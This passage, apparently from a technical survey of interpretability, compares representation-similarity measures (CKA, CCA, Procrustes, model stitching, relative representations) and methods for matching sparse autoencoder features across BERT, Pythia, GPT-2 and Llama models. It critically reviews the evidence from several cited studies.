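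Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) disregards the amount of variation. It looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has used up the available directions. The *i*th correlation is

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_A,\,w_B}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(w_A^\top A,\ w_B^\top B\big)$$

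The simplest overall score is the mean of these correlations. Invertible linear transformations, including stretching, don't change the correlations, so a property that changes the activations slightly counts as much as one that changes them a lot. A common variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the first model's activations. CCA needs more inputs than neurons, because otherwise it can find perfect correlations between unrelated representations.

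Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation *R*. Its square is

$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\|B-RA\|_F^2=\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2-2\,\|AB^\top\|_*$$

The norm with the asterisk is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes). In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) print *A*ᵀ*B* in the last term, but it has to be *AB*ᵀ when neurons are rows. They first scale each matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. Like CKA, Procrustes distance then ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but the two measures weigh low-variance directions differently.

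Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. For each input *i*, let *N*ₐ(*i*) be the *k* other inputs with the closest activations in the first model, and *N*ᵦ(*i*) the *k* closest in the second. A common form of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If two models share three of each input's five nearest neighbours, the score is 0.6. Rotating or scaling a representation doesn't change the score, nor does any distortion that preserves each input's nearest neighbours. The score measures only local arrangement, so two models can get a perfect score and still place distant groups of sentences quite differently.

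### Model stitching

None of these scores takes account of what a model does with its activations. Model stitching does so by feeding the early layers of one model into the later layers of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, put a small connecting layer *s* between the two parts. If *r* is the output of one model's early layers and *g* is the other model, the stitching penalty at layer ℓ is

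$$\min_{s\in S}\ \mathcal{L}(g_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(g)$$

Here *g* with the subscript > ℓ stands for the layers of *g* after layer ℓ, and the loss can be the error rate on a task. The researcher trains only the connecting layer and leaves both models frozen.

The set *S* of permitted connecting layers determines which differences the penalty ignores. If *S* contains all rotations, rotating *r* does not change the penalty. If it contains all linear maps, stretching *r* does not change it either. Identity stitching uses no connecting layer, so even swapping two neurons can greatly increase the penalty. A very flexible connecting layer, however, could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept theirs simple and tested it on an untrained network, whose layers gave a high penalty.

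A stitching penalty is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8 because it is measured in the units of the task, such as percentage points of accuracy. It is also unaffected by useless activations. Adding 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector would lower CKA, but a linear connecting layer can discard them. The penalty can also differ depending on which model supplies the early layers. In image classifiers, the early layers of a model trained on 25,000 pictures improved a model trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the reverse.

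CKA and stitching can disagree. Bansal and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on labels with one that learned its representation from unlabelled images. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, yet stitching the models together lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. All their experiments used images, and they expected that results for language might differ.

A low penalty shows that the later layers of one model can do the task with the other model's activations, but the two models may still solve it differently. Few MNLI pairs break the overlap rule, so a stitched model could lose information about sentence structure and still do well on MNLI, and the loss would be visible only on a test like HANS.

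### Deleting a small but decisive direction

Suppose a representation has two perpendicular, uncorrelated directions. The activations have a variance of 100 along the first, perhaps because it reflects the genre of the text, and a variance of 1 along the second. The second direction carries the syntactic feature that decides the answer on HANS, with a value of +1 if the hypothesis keeps the premise's subject and object in their roles and −1 if it swaps them. A researcher deletes the second direction and compares the result with the original representation.

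With the two directions as axes, *AA*ᵀ is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. Both *AB*ᵀ and *BB*ᵀ are proportional to one with entries 100 and 0. CKA is therefore

$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}\approx 0.99995$$

For Procrustes distance, scaling both matrices to a norm of 1 leaves the original with singular values √(100/101) and √(1/101), and the reduced version with 1 and 0. The squared distance is

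$$2-2\sqrt{\tfrac{100}{101}}\approx 0.0099$$

| Score | Perfect agreement | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.0099 (maximum 2) |
| Mean CCA correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | about 0.5 |

Mean CCA falls to 0.5 because one direction still correlates perfectly and the other not at all. With many inputs, nearest-neighbour overlap also falls to about 0.5, because each input's closest neighbours share its syntactic value before the deletion, but only about half do afterwards. In a real representation with hundreds of dimensions, inputs lie much further apart, and the large directions would have more influence on which inputs are closest.

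The model in this example has lost everything it needs for HANS, yet CKA and Procrustes distance barely change. CCA is more sensitive, but its mean correlation would have fallen just as far if the small direction had contained only noise.

### Testing sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues argue that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They tested specificity on five pairs of BERT-base models with different pretraining seeds, expecting the same layer in two such models to be similar. Under PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same model. Procrustes distance was smaller between matching layers of two models than between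 different layers of one model only when those different layers were four or five layers apart.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's activations, starting with the smallest. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then trained linear probes for sentiment on SST-2. They counted a change as detectable when it exceeded the average distance between models with different pretraining seeds. With all components present, probe accuracy in the last layer was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

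| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Measured by CKA, a representation that had lost almost all its components differed from the original no more than a representation from another pretraining run did.

The reason is the same as in the two-direction example. If two representations have the same axes but different singular values, λᵢ and μᵢ, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of (λᵢ − μᵢ)², while CKA is the sum of λᵢ²μᵢ² divided by a scaling factor. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another can contribute 100 times as much to the Procrustes distance, but 10,000 times as much to CKA.

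CKA can still lead to correct predictions about a model's behaviour. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned three kinds of language model on twelve tasks. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, CKA was high between the later layers of a fine-tuned model, which suggested that the last few layers added little. They tested this by feeding an earlier layer's output directly to the classifier. Removing RoBERTa's top four layers reduced its accuracy on Yelp reviews only from 96.1% to 95.5%. In ELECTRA, which has a different pretraining task, the later layers were dissimilar on most tasks, and removing almost any of them hurt performance badly. These predictions concern accuracy on familiar data, where the largest directions may matter most.

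### Agreement and out-of-distribution accuracy

A more demanding test is whether models with similar representations also do similarly well in new conditions. Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations and used the most accurate one in each set as the reference. They then computed how far every other representation was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed. The rank correlation between the two is high if representations farther from the reference also differ more from it in accuracy.

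They did this for probe accuracy and for accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, including HANS. For HANS they used the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned, and computed the distances using ordinary MNLI sentences. The table shows Spearman rank correlations. For tests that compared one layer at a time, these are averaged over layers.

| What varied | Accuracy tested | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
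|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Pairs that test antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
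| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Pairs that test numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

No measure is best in every case. Procrustes distance has the highest average, 0.580, but only because it is never far behind the best measure. CKA does best when the layer varies, which changes the representation greatly, and worse when the differences lie in smaller components.

The specificity test treated any response to the random seed as a flaw, but the HANS result shows that the distances between seeds partly reflect how differently the models perform on HANS. This information is present in activations on MNLI sentences, so finding such differences doesn't require running the models on HANS, although choosing the reference model does require HANS scores. The distances alone also don't show which of two models would generalise better.

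The last two rows of the table come from 100 smaller BERT models, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. On numerical reasoning, the correlations at most layers were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The measures did no better on 100 image classifiers tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered photographs, with an average correlation of at most about 0.06. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied too little between these models, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to account for. The HANS result may therefore depend on the models having the same pretrained weights and very different accuracies.

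### The ten best and ten worst BERT runs

Brown and colleagues used the same 100 copies but selected only the ten that did best on the misleading overlap pairs and the ten that did worst. They compared all 190 pairings of these 20 models layer by layer, using identity stitching and CKA on MNLI sentences. Identity stitching is reasonable here because the copies' neurons still largely correspond.

Stitching at early layers barely reduced MNLI accuracy for any pair. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, stitching a good copy to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while stitching two good copies or two bad ones still had almost no effect. The difference between the groups is therefore concentrated in roughly the last three of BERT's twelve layers, which a test on HANS alone could not have shown.

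CKA separated the groups in the same layers, although the paper's wording is confusing. It describes the plotted numbers as CKA values and reports that they are higher between the groups than within them. If the numbers were similarities, good copies would resemble bad ones more than they resembled one another, which is hard to reconcile with the stitching result. The paper also combines all *L* layers into a single distance,

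$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\arccos\big(\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H'_i)\big)^2}$$

where *H*ᵢ and *H*′ᵢ are the two models' activations at layer *i*. For this distance, higher explicitly means less similar, and the good and bad copies form two separate clusters. The layer-by-layer numbers are therefore most likely dissimilarities as well.

This success for CKA seems to conflict with the layer-by-layer correlations that Ding and colleagues report for HANS.

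| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 |
| 6 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 |

Here CKA is most informative in layers 6 and 7, before the groups separate in the other study, and least informative in layer 12.

Part of the explanation may be that the studies test different things. Comparing the extremes mostly means comparing the two groups of copies that Juneja and colleagues found on the loss surface. A measure can separate those groups without correctly ranking the 88 copies in the larger one, but a rank correlation over all 100 copies depends heavily on that ranking. Conversely, small but consistent differences in the middle layers can produce a good ranking but barely change the group averages.

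The choice of activations may matter too. Brown and colleagues compared activations at every position in the input, apparently including the padding that fills each short sentence pair up to 512 positions. They also recorded each layer's output before the model added it to the running total. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* compares small transformers of different sizes and seeds, trained on an artificial language. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions on tests of generalisation, and whether they did depended partly on which representation the researchers compared.

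The two BERT studies found the clearest CKA difference between the copies in different places, so a CKA score from one layer is weak evidence that two models generalise alike.

### High agreement between models that answer differently

Agreement between activations also does not show whether two models use the same features. For example, the sound and shortcut classifiers described earlier would agree perfectly on every score computed from their activations.

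Usama and Chang gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the models' activations at the last position of each question. On average, the activations were more similar on hard questions, which at most four models answered correctly, than on easy ones, which at least ten answered correctly. Average CKA was 0.897 on hard questions and 0.830 on easy ones, and nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.645 and 0.584. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones.

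CKA between two models was also no higher on questions they answered alike. It averaged 0.906 on those questions and 0.951 on questions they answered differently. It was 0.959 on questions both models got wrong and 0.897 on questions both got right.

These scores partly reflect things other than learning. In a baseline test, models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Plain CKA also tends to be too high when there are few inputs and many neurons. There were only five questions that all 14 models solved, so the CKA of 0.912 on those five is very weak evidence of agreement. Brown and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for this bias.

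Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model, where it was right 66% of the time. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the procedure. The researchers conclude that the models share information about correctness but don't use it. However, always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe found little shared information. The small effect of deleting its directions is therefore weak evidence about whether the models use whatever else they have in common.

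### Relative representations

CKA can show how far fine-tuning has moved a representation, but not in which direction. A researcher who wants to know whether a model now associates a group of people with something bad needs the direction too. Relative representations provide it by describing each sentence through its similarity to a fixed list of other sentences, called anchors. For a sentence *x* and anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the relative representation is

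$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \cos(e(x),e(a_m))\big)$$

where *e*(*x*) is the model's activation vector for the sentence. Each model processes the anchors itself, so the *i*th number always means "similarity to anchor *i*", whatever the model's own coordinates are. Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations leaves *r*(*x*) unchanged. Two models of different widths also produce lists of the same length, and nobody has to fit a map between them.

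Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, used this to compare fine-tuned models with their originals. They averaged each sentence's final-layer activations over its tokens and used 1,000 neutral sentences as anchors. For each social group, they wrote 50 neutral sentences *T*, such as statements that its members go to the park. They also used 100 positive sentences *P*, about things like joy and love, and 100 negative sentences *N*, about things like shame and oppression. Their bias score is

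$$B=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big[\bar d(t,N)-\bar d(t,P)\big]$$

where each *d* with a bar is the average distance between relative representations. *B* is positive if sentences about the group lie closer to the positive sentences. The representational bias shift, Δ*B*, is the fine-tuned model's score minus the original's, so a negative value means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

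They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on either harmless or harmful examples, then mixed the weights of the two versions in five proportions to get intermediate cases. In 15 of 18 combinations of model, training method and benchmark, Δ*B* correlated significantly with the change in the model's measured bias or toxicity. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for Llama on a test of agreement with stereotypes. The correlation was weaker for Gemma, the smallest model, and sometimes close to zero.

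The researchers also compared their method with three alternatives on Llama. The table gives the AUC for detecting models whose bias had increased.

| Method | Harmful responses | Agreement with stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | 0.964 | 0.949 |
| Amount of change according to CKA | 0.864 | 0.753 |
| Cosine similarities within each model | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Cosine similarities after Procrustes alignment | 0.567 | 0.513 |

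Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.89 and 0.91 for relative representations on what appear to be the same tests, so the lead of relative representations over CKA on harmful responses may be small. Procrustes alignment was used to compare sentences about groups in the fine-tuned model with positive and negative sentences in the original, so it couldn't capture changes in how the fine-tuned model represents positive and negative sentences. Its poor result applies only to this use of alignment and doesn't test Procrustes distance as a measure of agreement.

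Δ*B* depended far more on the training data than on the fine-tuning seed. Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Llama three times on each data set. The mean Δ*B* was 0.291 after training on harmless examples and −0.051 after training on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.003 in both cases.

The copies of BERT varied much more on HANS, but the two results are compatible. Harmful examples directly train the behaviour that Δ*B* is meant to track, whereas MNLI contains little evidence for or against the overlap rule, so how much a copy relies on that rule depends more on chance. Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional exceptions. If 12% of Llama runs were unusual, like the 12 copies of BERT in the smaller group on the loss surface, three runs would include none of them about 68% of the time.

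## Matching individual features between separately trained models

A score for a whole representation can stay high after a model loses one small direction, even if that direction determines the answer. Researchers therefore also compare models feature by feature. They usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and look for matching latents. If a latent has no match, the other model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have divided up the same activations differently. This happens even with two SAEs trained on the same model.

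### Four tests of whether two latents are the same

The simplest test is the cosine similarity between the two features' decoder directions. This makes sense for two SAEs trained on the same model, because their decoder directions lie in the same activation space. It also makes some sense for copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same weights, because their neurons still largely correspond. For models pretrained separately, the cosine compares unrelated axes, and it isn't defined if the models have different widths.

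Comparing activations avoids the problem of coordinates. A researcher runs both models on the same text and correlates the activations of one latent from each model, token by token. But the correlation depends on the text. Suppose one model's latent is on when word overlap is high, and the other's when the premise entails the hypothesis. On the 1,000 sentence pairs from the earlier example, their activations have a correlation of 0.8, although the latents represent different properties. On pairs where overlap and entailment are independent, the correlation is 0.

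To test whether the two latents affect the outputs in the same way, a researcher sets one latent to zero in each model and compares how the outputs change. In the two-direction model described earlier, the overlap feature would pass the first two tests but fail this one, because only the shortcut classifier uses it.

The last test applies to a whole dictionary. A researcher takes an SAE trained on one model, feeds it activations *h* from another, and measures how well its output *ĥ* reconstructs them. The usual score is explained variance,

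$$EV = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where *h* with a bar is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always answering with the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

### One-to-one matching

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so latent 7 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 3,000 in another. The easiest procedure gives each latent its most similar counterpart, but several latents can then end up with the same one. Suppose one dictionary has latents *a* and *b*, the other has *p* and *q*, and their decoder directions have these cosines:

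| | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| *b* | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Latents *a* and *b* are both closest to *p*. If each latent can have only one partner, pairing *a* with *p* leaves *b* with *q*, for a total cosine of 1.00. Pairing *a* with *q* and *b* with *p* gives a higher total, 1.65, so it is the better match overall even though *a* isn't paired with its nearest neighbour.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of this kind for a whole dictionary without trying every possibility. With decoder directions *d*ᵢ in one SAE and *d*′ⱼ in the other, it finds the reordering π that achieves

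$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \cos\big(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

This method gives every latent a partner, even latents that resemble nothing in the other dictionary, so researchers also need a similarity cutoff. A common choice is a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched latents between SAEs by running the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

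Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The cosine similarities fell mostly into two groups, close matches and nearly unrelated pairs, which makes the cutoff for counting a feature as shared less arbitrary. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead of a unique partner hardly changed the share.

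Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict when the latent was active with 86.5% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that other SAE would probably have missed the feature. On average, though, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions.

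The overlap between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose gave the SAE more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, overlapped less between seeds than SAEs with the penalty on ‖*z*‖₁ described earlier. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with that penalty, found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. The low figure for Llama may come from the larger dictionary, the larger model or both.

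### How often a latent reappears

A comparison of two SAEs shows whether a latent reappeared once, not how likely it is to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this probability by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. If *d*ᵢ is the anchor latent's decoder direction and *d*ⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ are the directions in SAE number *k*, the estimate is

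$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big)\geq 0.7\Big\}$$

They call a latent stable if this is at least 0.95 (it reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (at most 4 SAEs). About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs would typically share about three quarters of their latents. That is well above the 42% for Pythia-160M, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a dictionary half the size.

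Removing stable latents lowered explained variance and harmed GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They did this because the stable latents were active more often, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on the predictions.

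Stable and unstable latents also tended to represent different things. Unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to phrases like "no longer". Automatically generated descriptions contained the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell whether a latent was stable from its description alone in 88 of 100 cases. However, stability does not show whether a feature is robust or spurious. A fine-tuned model may use a latent for "no longer" as a shortcut for "contradiction" even if that latent is stable in every dictionary.

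The share of unstable latents depended heavily on the type of SAE.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

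HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The most stable SAE gave the worst reconstruction, but JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable latents, so the trade-off isn't strict. In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE, and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

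In the main set-up, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so too little training does not fully explain instability. Stability does distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable latents, yet some of their latents still got high scores for automatic descriptions. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore recommends stability as a check on claims based on a single SAE.

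### Different latents for the same subspace

Two SAEs can describe the same part of the activation space without having a single latent in common. Suppose one SAE has three latents that point along three perpendicular axes. Another SAE has these three latents in the same space:

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent *p* | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Latent *q* | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Latent *r* | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

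These directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each entry is also the cosine between a latent in the second SAE and one in the first. Both sets of latents span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine is 0.67, so no pair reaches the cutoff of 0.7 and a matching study would report that the SAEs share no features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents in one SAE had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they occupy, of 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for the stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as those of their own run. A subspace that spans 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of a random direction's squared length anyway, so this result is more informative about the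 first few directions than about the subspace as a whole.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data to test whether a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

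Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents of two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will match one to one as the data grow. They assume that both SAEs have the same objective, that training finds its best solution, and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. Features crowded into a plane can violate the uniqueness condition. Training may also fail to find the best solution, which Paulo and Belrose attribute to the many local optima in the SAE's loss.

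When an SAE is trained on limited data, good reconstruction is weak evidence that its latents are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

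### Two models and two dictionaries

When SAEs are trained on different models, their features can fail to match because of the SAEs' seeds, the models' seeds or both. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs that differed only in their seeds shared 42% of their features. If SAEs on two separately pretrained models shared 40% by the same test, they would match almost as well as two SAEs on the same model. A comparison between models is therefore hard to interpret without a second SAE on each model as a baseline.

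A shared seed causes the opposite error. Two SAEs that start from the same random weights may end up with similar latents because training only partly changed those weights. One study successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

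Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison across language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They mainly compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, and the first generation of Gemma 2B with the second. The models in each pair have different widths, so latents could not be matched by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. Instead, Lan, Torr and colleagues paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This required models that split text into the same tokens.

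They then tested whether the paired latents were arranged alike in the two dictionaries. One of their scores was a version of canonical correlation analysis. Another was the correlation between the distances separating latents in one dictionary and the distances separating their partners in the other. For almost every pair of layers after the first, the canonical correlation score was higher than random pairings would give, with *p*-values of 0.01 or less. The distance score was also higher than for random pairings in many cases, but it was much lower than the canonical correlation score.

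These scores cover only a selection of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs with at least one word in common among their five strongest tokens. For their main results, they also dropped pairs in which several latents had the same partner. The remaining pairs are good evidence that some latents correspond and have similar neighbours, but they don't establish what share of a dictionary's latents have counterparts. The correlations also came from only 22,500 to 30,000 tokens. A latent active on 0.2% of tokens would be active about 45 to 60 times, which makes its best match uncertain.

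### Moving a dictionary between Pythia runs

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether an SAE trained on one model works on another. The main comparison used nine runs of Pythia-70m with different pretraining seeds. An SAE trained on the first run reconstructed that run's activations well. On the other runs, its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was negative from the third of the six layers onward, meaning the SAE did worse there than a constant guess.

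McCann then used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation that brought each run's activations closest to the first run's. With the rotated activations as input, the same SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99 without retraining. The same method gave 0.976 to 0.990 for a tiny transformer trained to check brackets, again without retraining.

The rotations were large. McCann argues that they look like draws from the uniform distribution over all rotations, based partly on their distance from the identity matrix *I*. For a rotation *R* in *d* dimensions,

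$$\|R-I\|_F=\sqrt{2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)}$$

For Pythia-70m, *d* is 512, and the average distance was 31.99, almost exactly √1024 = 32. A distance this close to 32 shows only that the trace of *R* is close to zero, as it would also be if the second model had the same neurons in a completely different order. McCann rules out simple reordering with a separate test and finds that the eigenvalues of *R* are distributed as they would be for random rotations. These checks make a random rotation plausible but don't prove that the distribution is exactly uniform. The runs need aligning first whether or not it is.

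Restored reconstruction is limited evidence that two models share features. In the bracket model, the SAE also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore most of the reconstruction quality by aligning only the directions of greatest variance.

Comparing individual latents is a better test, and it gave more modest results. McCann ran the SAE on two Pythia runs and measured how well each latent's activations correlated between them. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after. Between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. Rotation therefore recovers part of what the latents respond to, but much of the difference between the runs remains.

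It is not yet known whether matched features have the same effects. Directions that steered the output of one Pythia run in a chosen way had different effects in the other runs when they were not rotated. The paper recommends rotating such directions before using them in another run. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's blog post about the work, presents the benefit of rotation as a prediction, so it still needs to be tested.

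### Why did the decoders match?

McCann's most puzzling result comes from comparing SAEs trained separately on each Pythia run. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in another with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the best cosine averaged 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation between runs should make this impossible. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and a randomly rotated one is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, and the best match among an SAE's 4,096 latents would be only about 0.16.

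An SAE's decoder has to reconstruct the same activations that its encoder takes in, so if those activations are rotated, the correct decoder directions rotate with them. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders work in rotated coordinates.

A more likely explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights and that training barely changed their decoders. The paper doesn't say how the SAEs were initialised. It reports training and evaluating them on 65,536 tokens of Pythia text (256 sequences of 256 tokens), whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens for each SAE. With eight latents per dimension, decoder directions close to their random starting points can still add up to almost any activation, so the encoder could adapt while the decoder stayed nearly the same. The shared starting weights would then produce high decoder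 cosines regardless of what the models had learned.

A learned match is also unlikely given how much data Ghosh and colleagues found SAEs need. When they compared SAEs trained on 5 million tokens from a single model, 2% of latents had strict matches. Independently initialised SAEs trained on a small fraction of that data would probably not do far better across different models.

This explanation is an inference, but it would be easy to test. If the SAEs had a common start, matching latents should usually have the same index, so that latent 7 in one SAE matches latent 7 in another. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds should then make the high cosines disappear. The failure of the unrotated SAE and its recovery after rotation don't depend on this explanation, because those experiments used only one SAE.

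McCann also describes high decoder cosines as the standard evidence in earlier work that separate models share features, and cites Lan and colleagues as an example, but they paired latents by their activations. The rotation result comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, was tested only on models up to the size of Pythia-70m, and has not yet been replicated.

### One dictionary for ten fine-tuned BERT models

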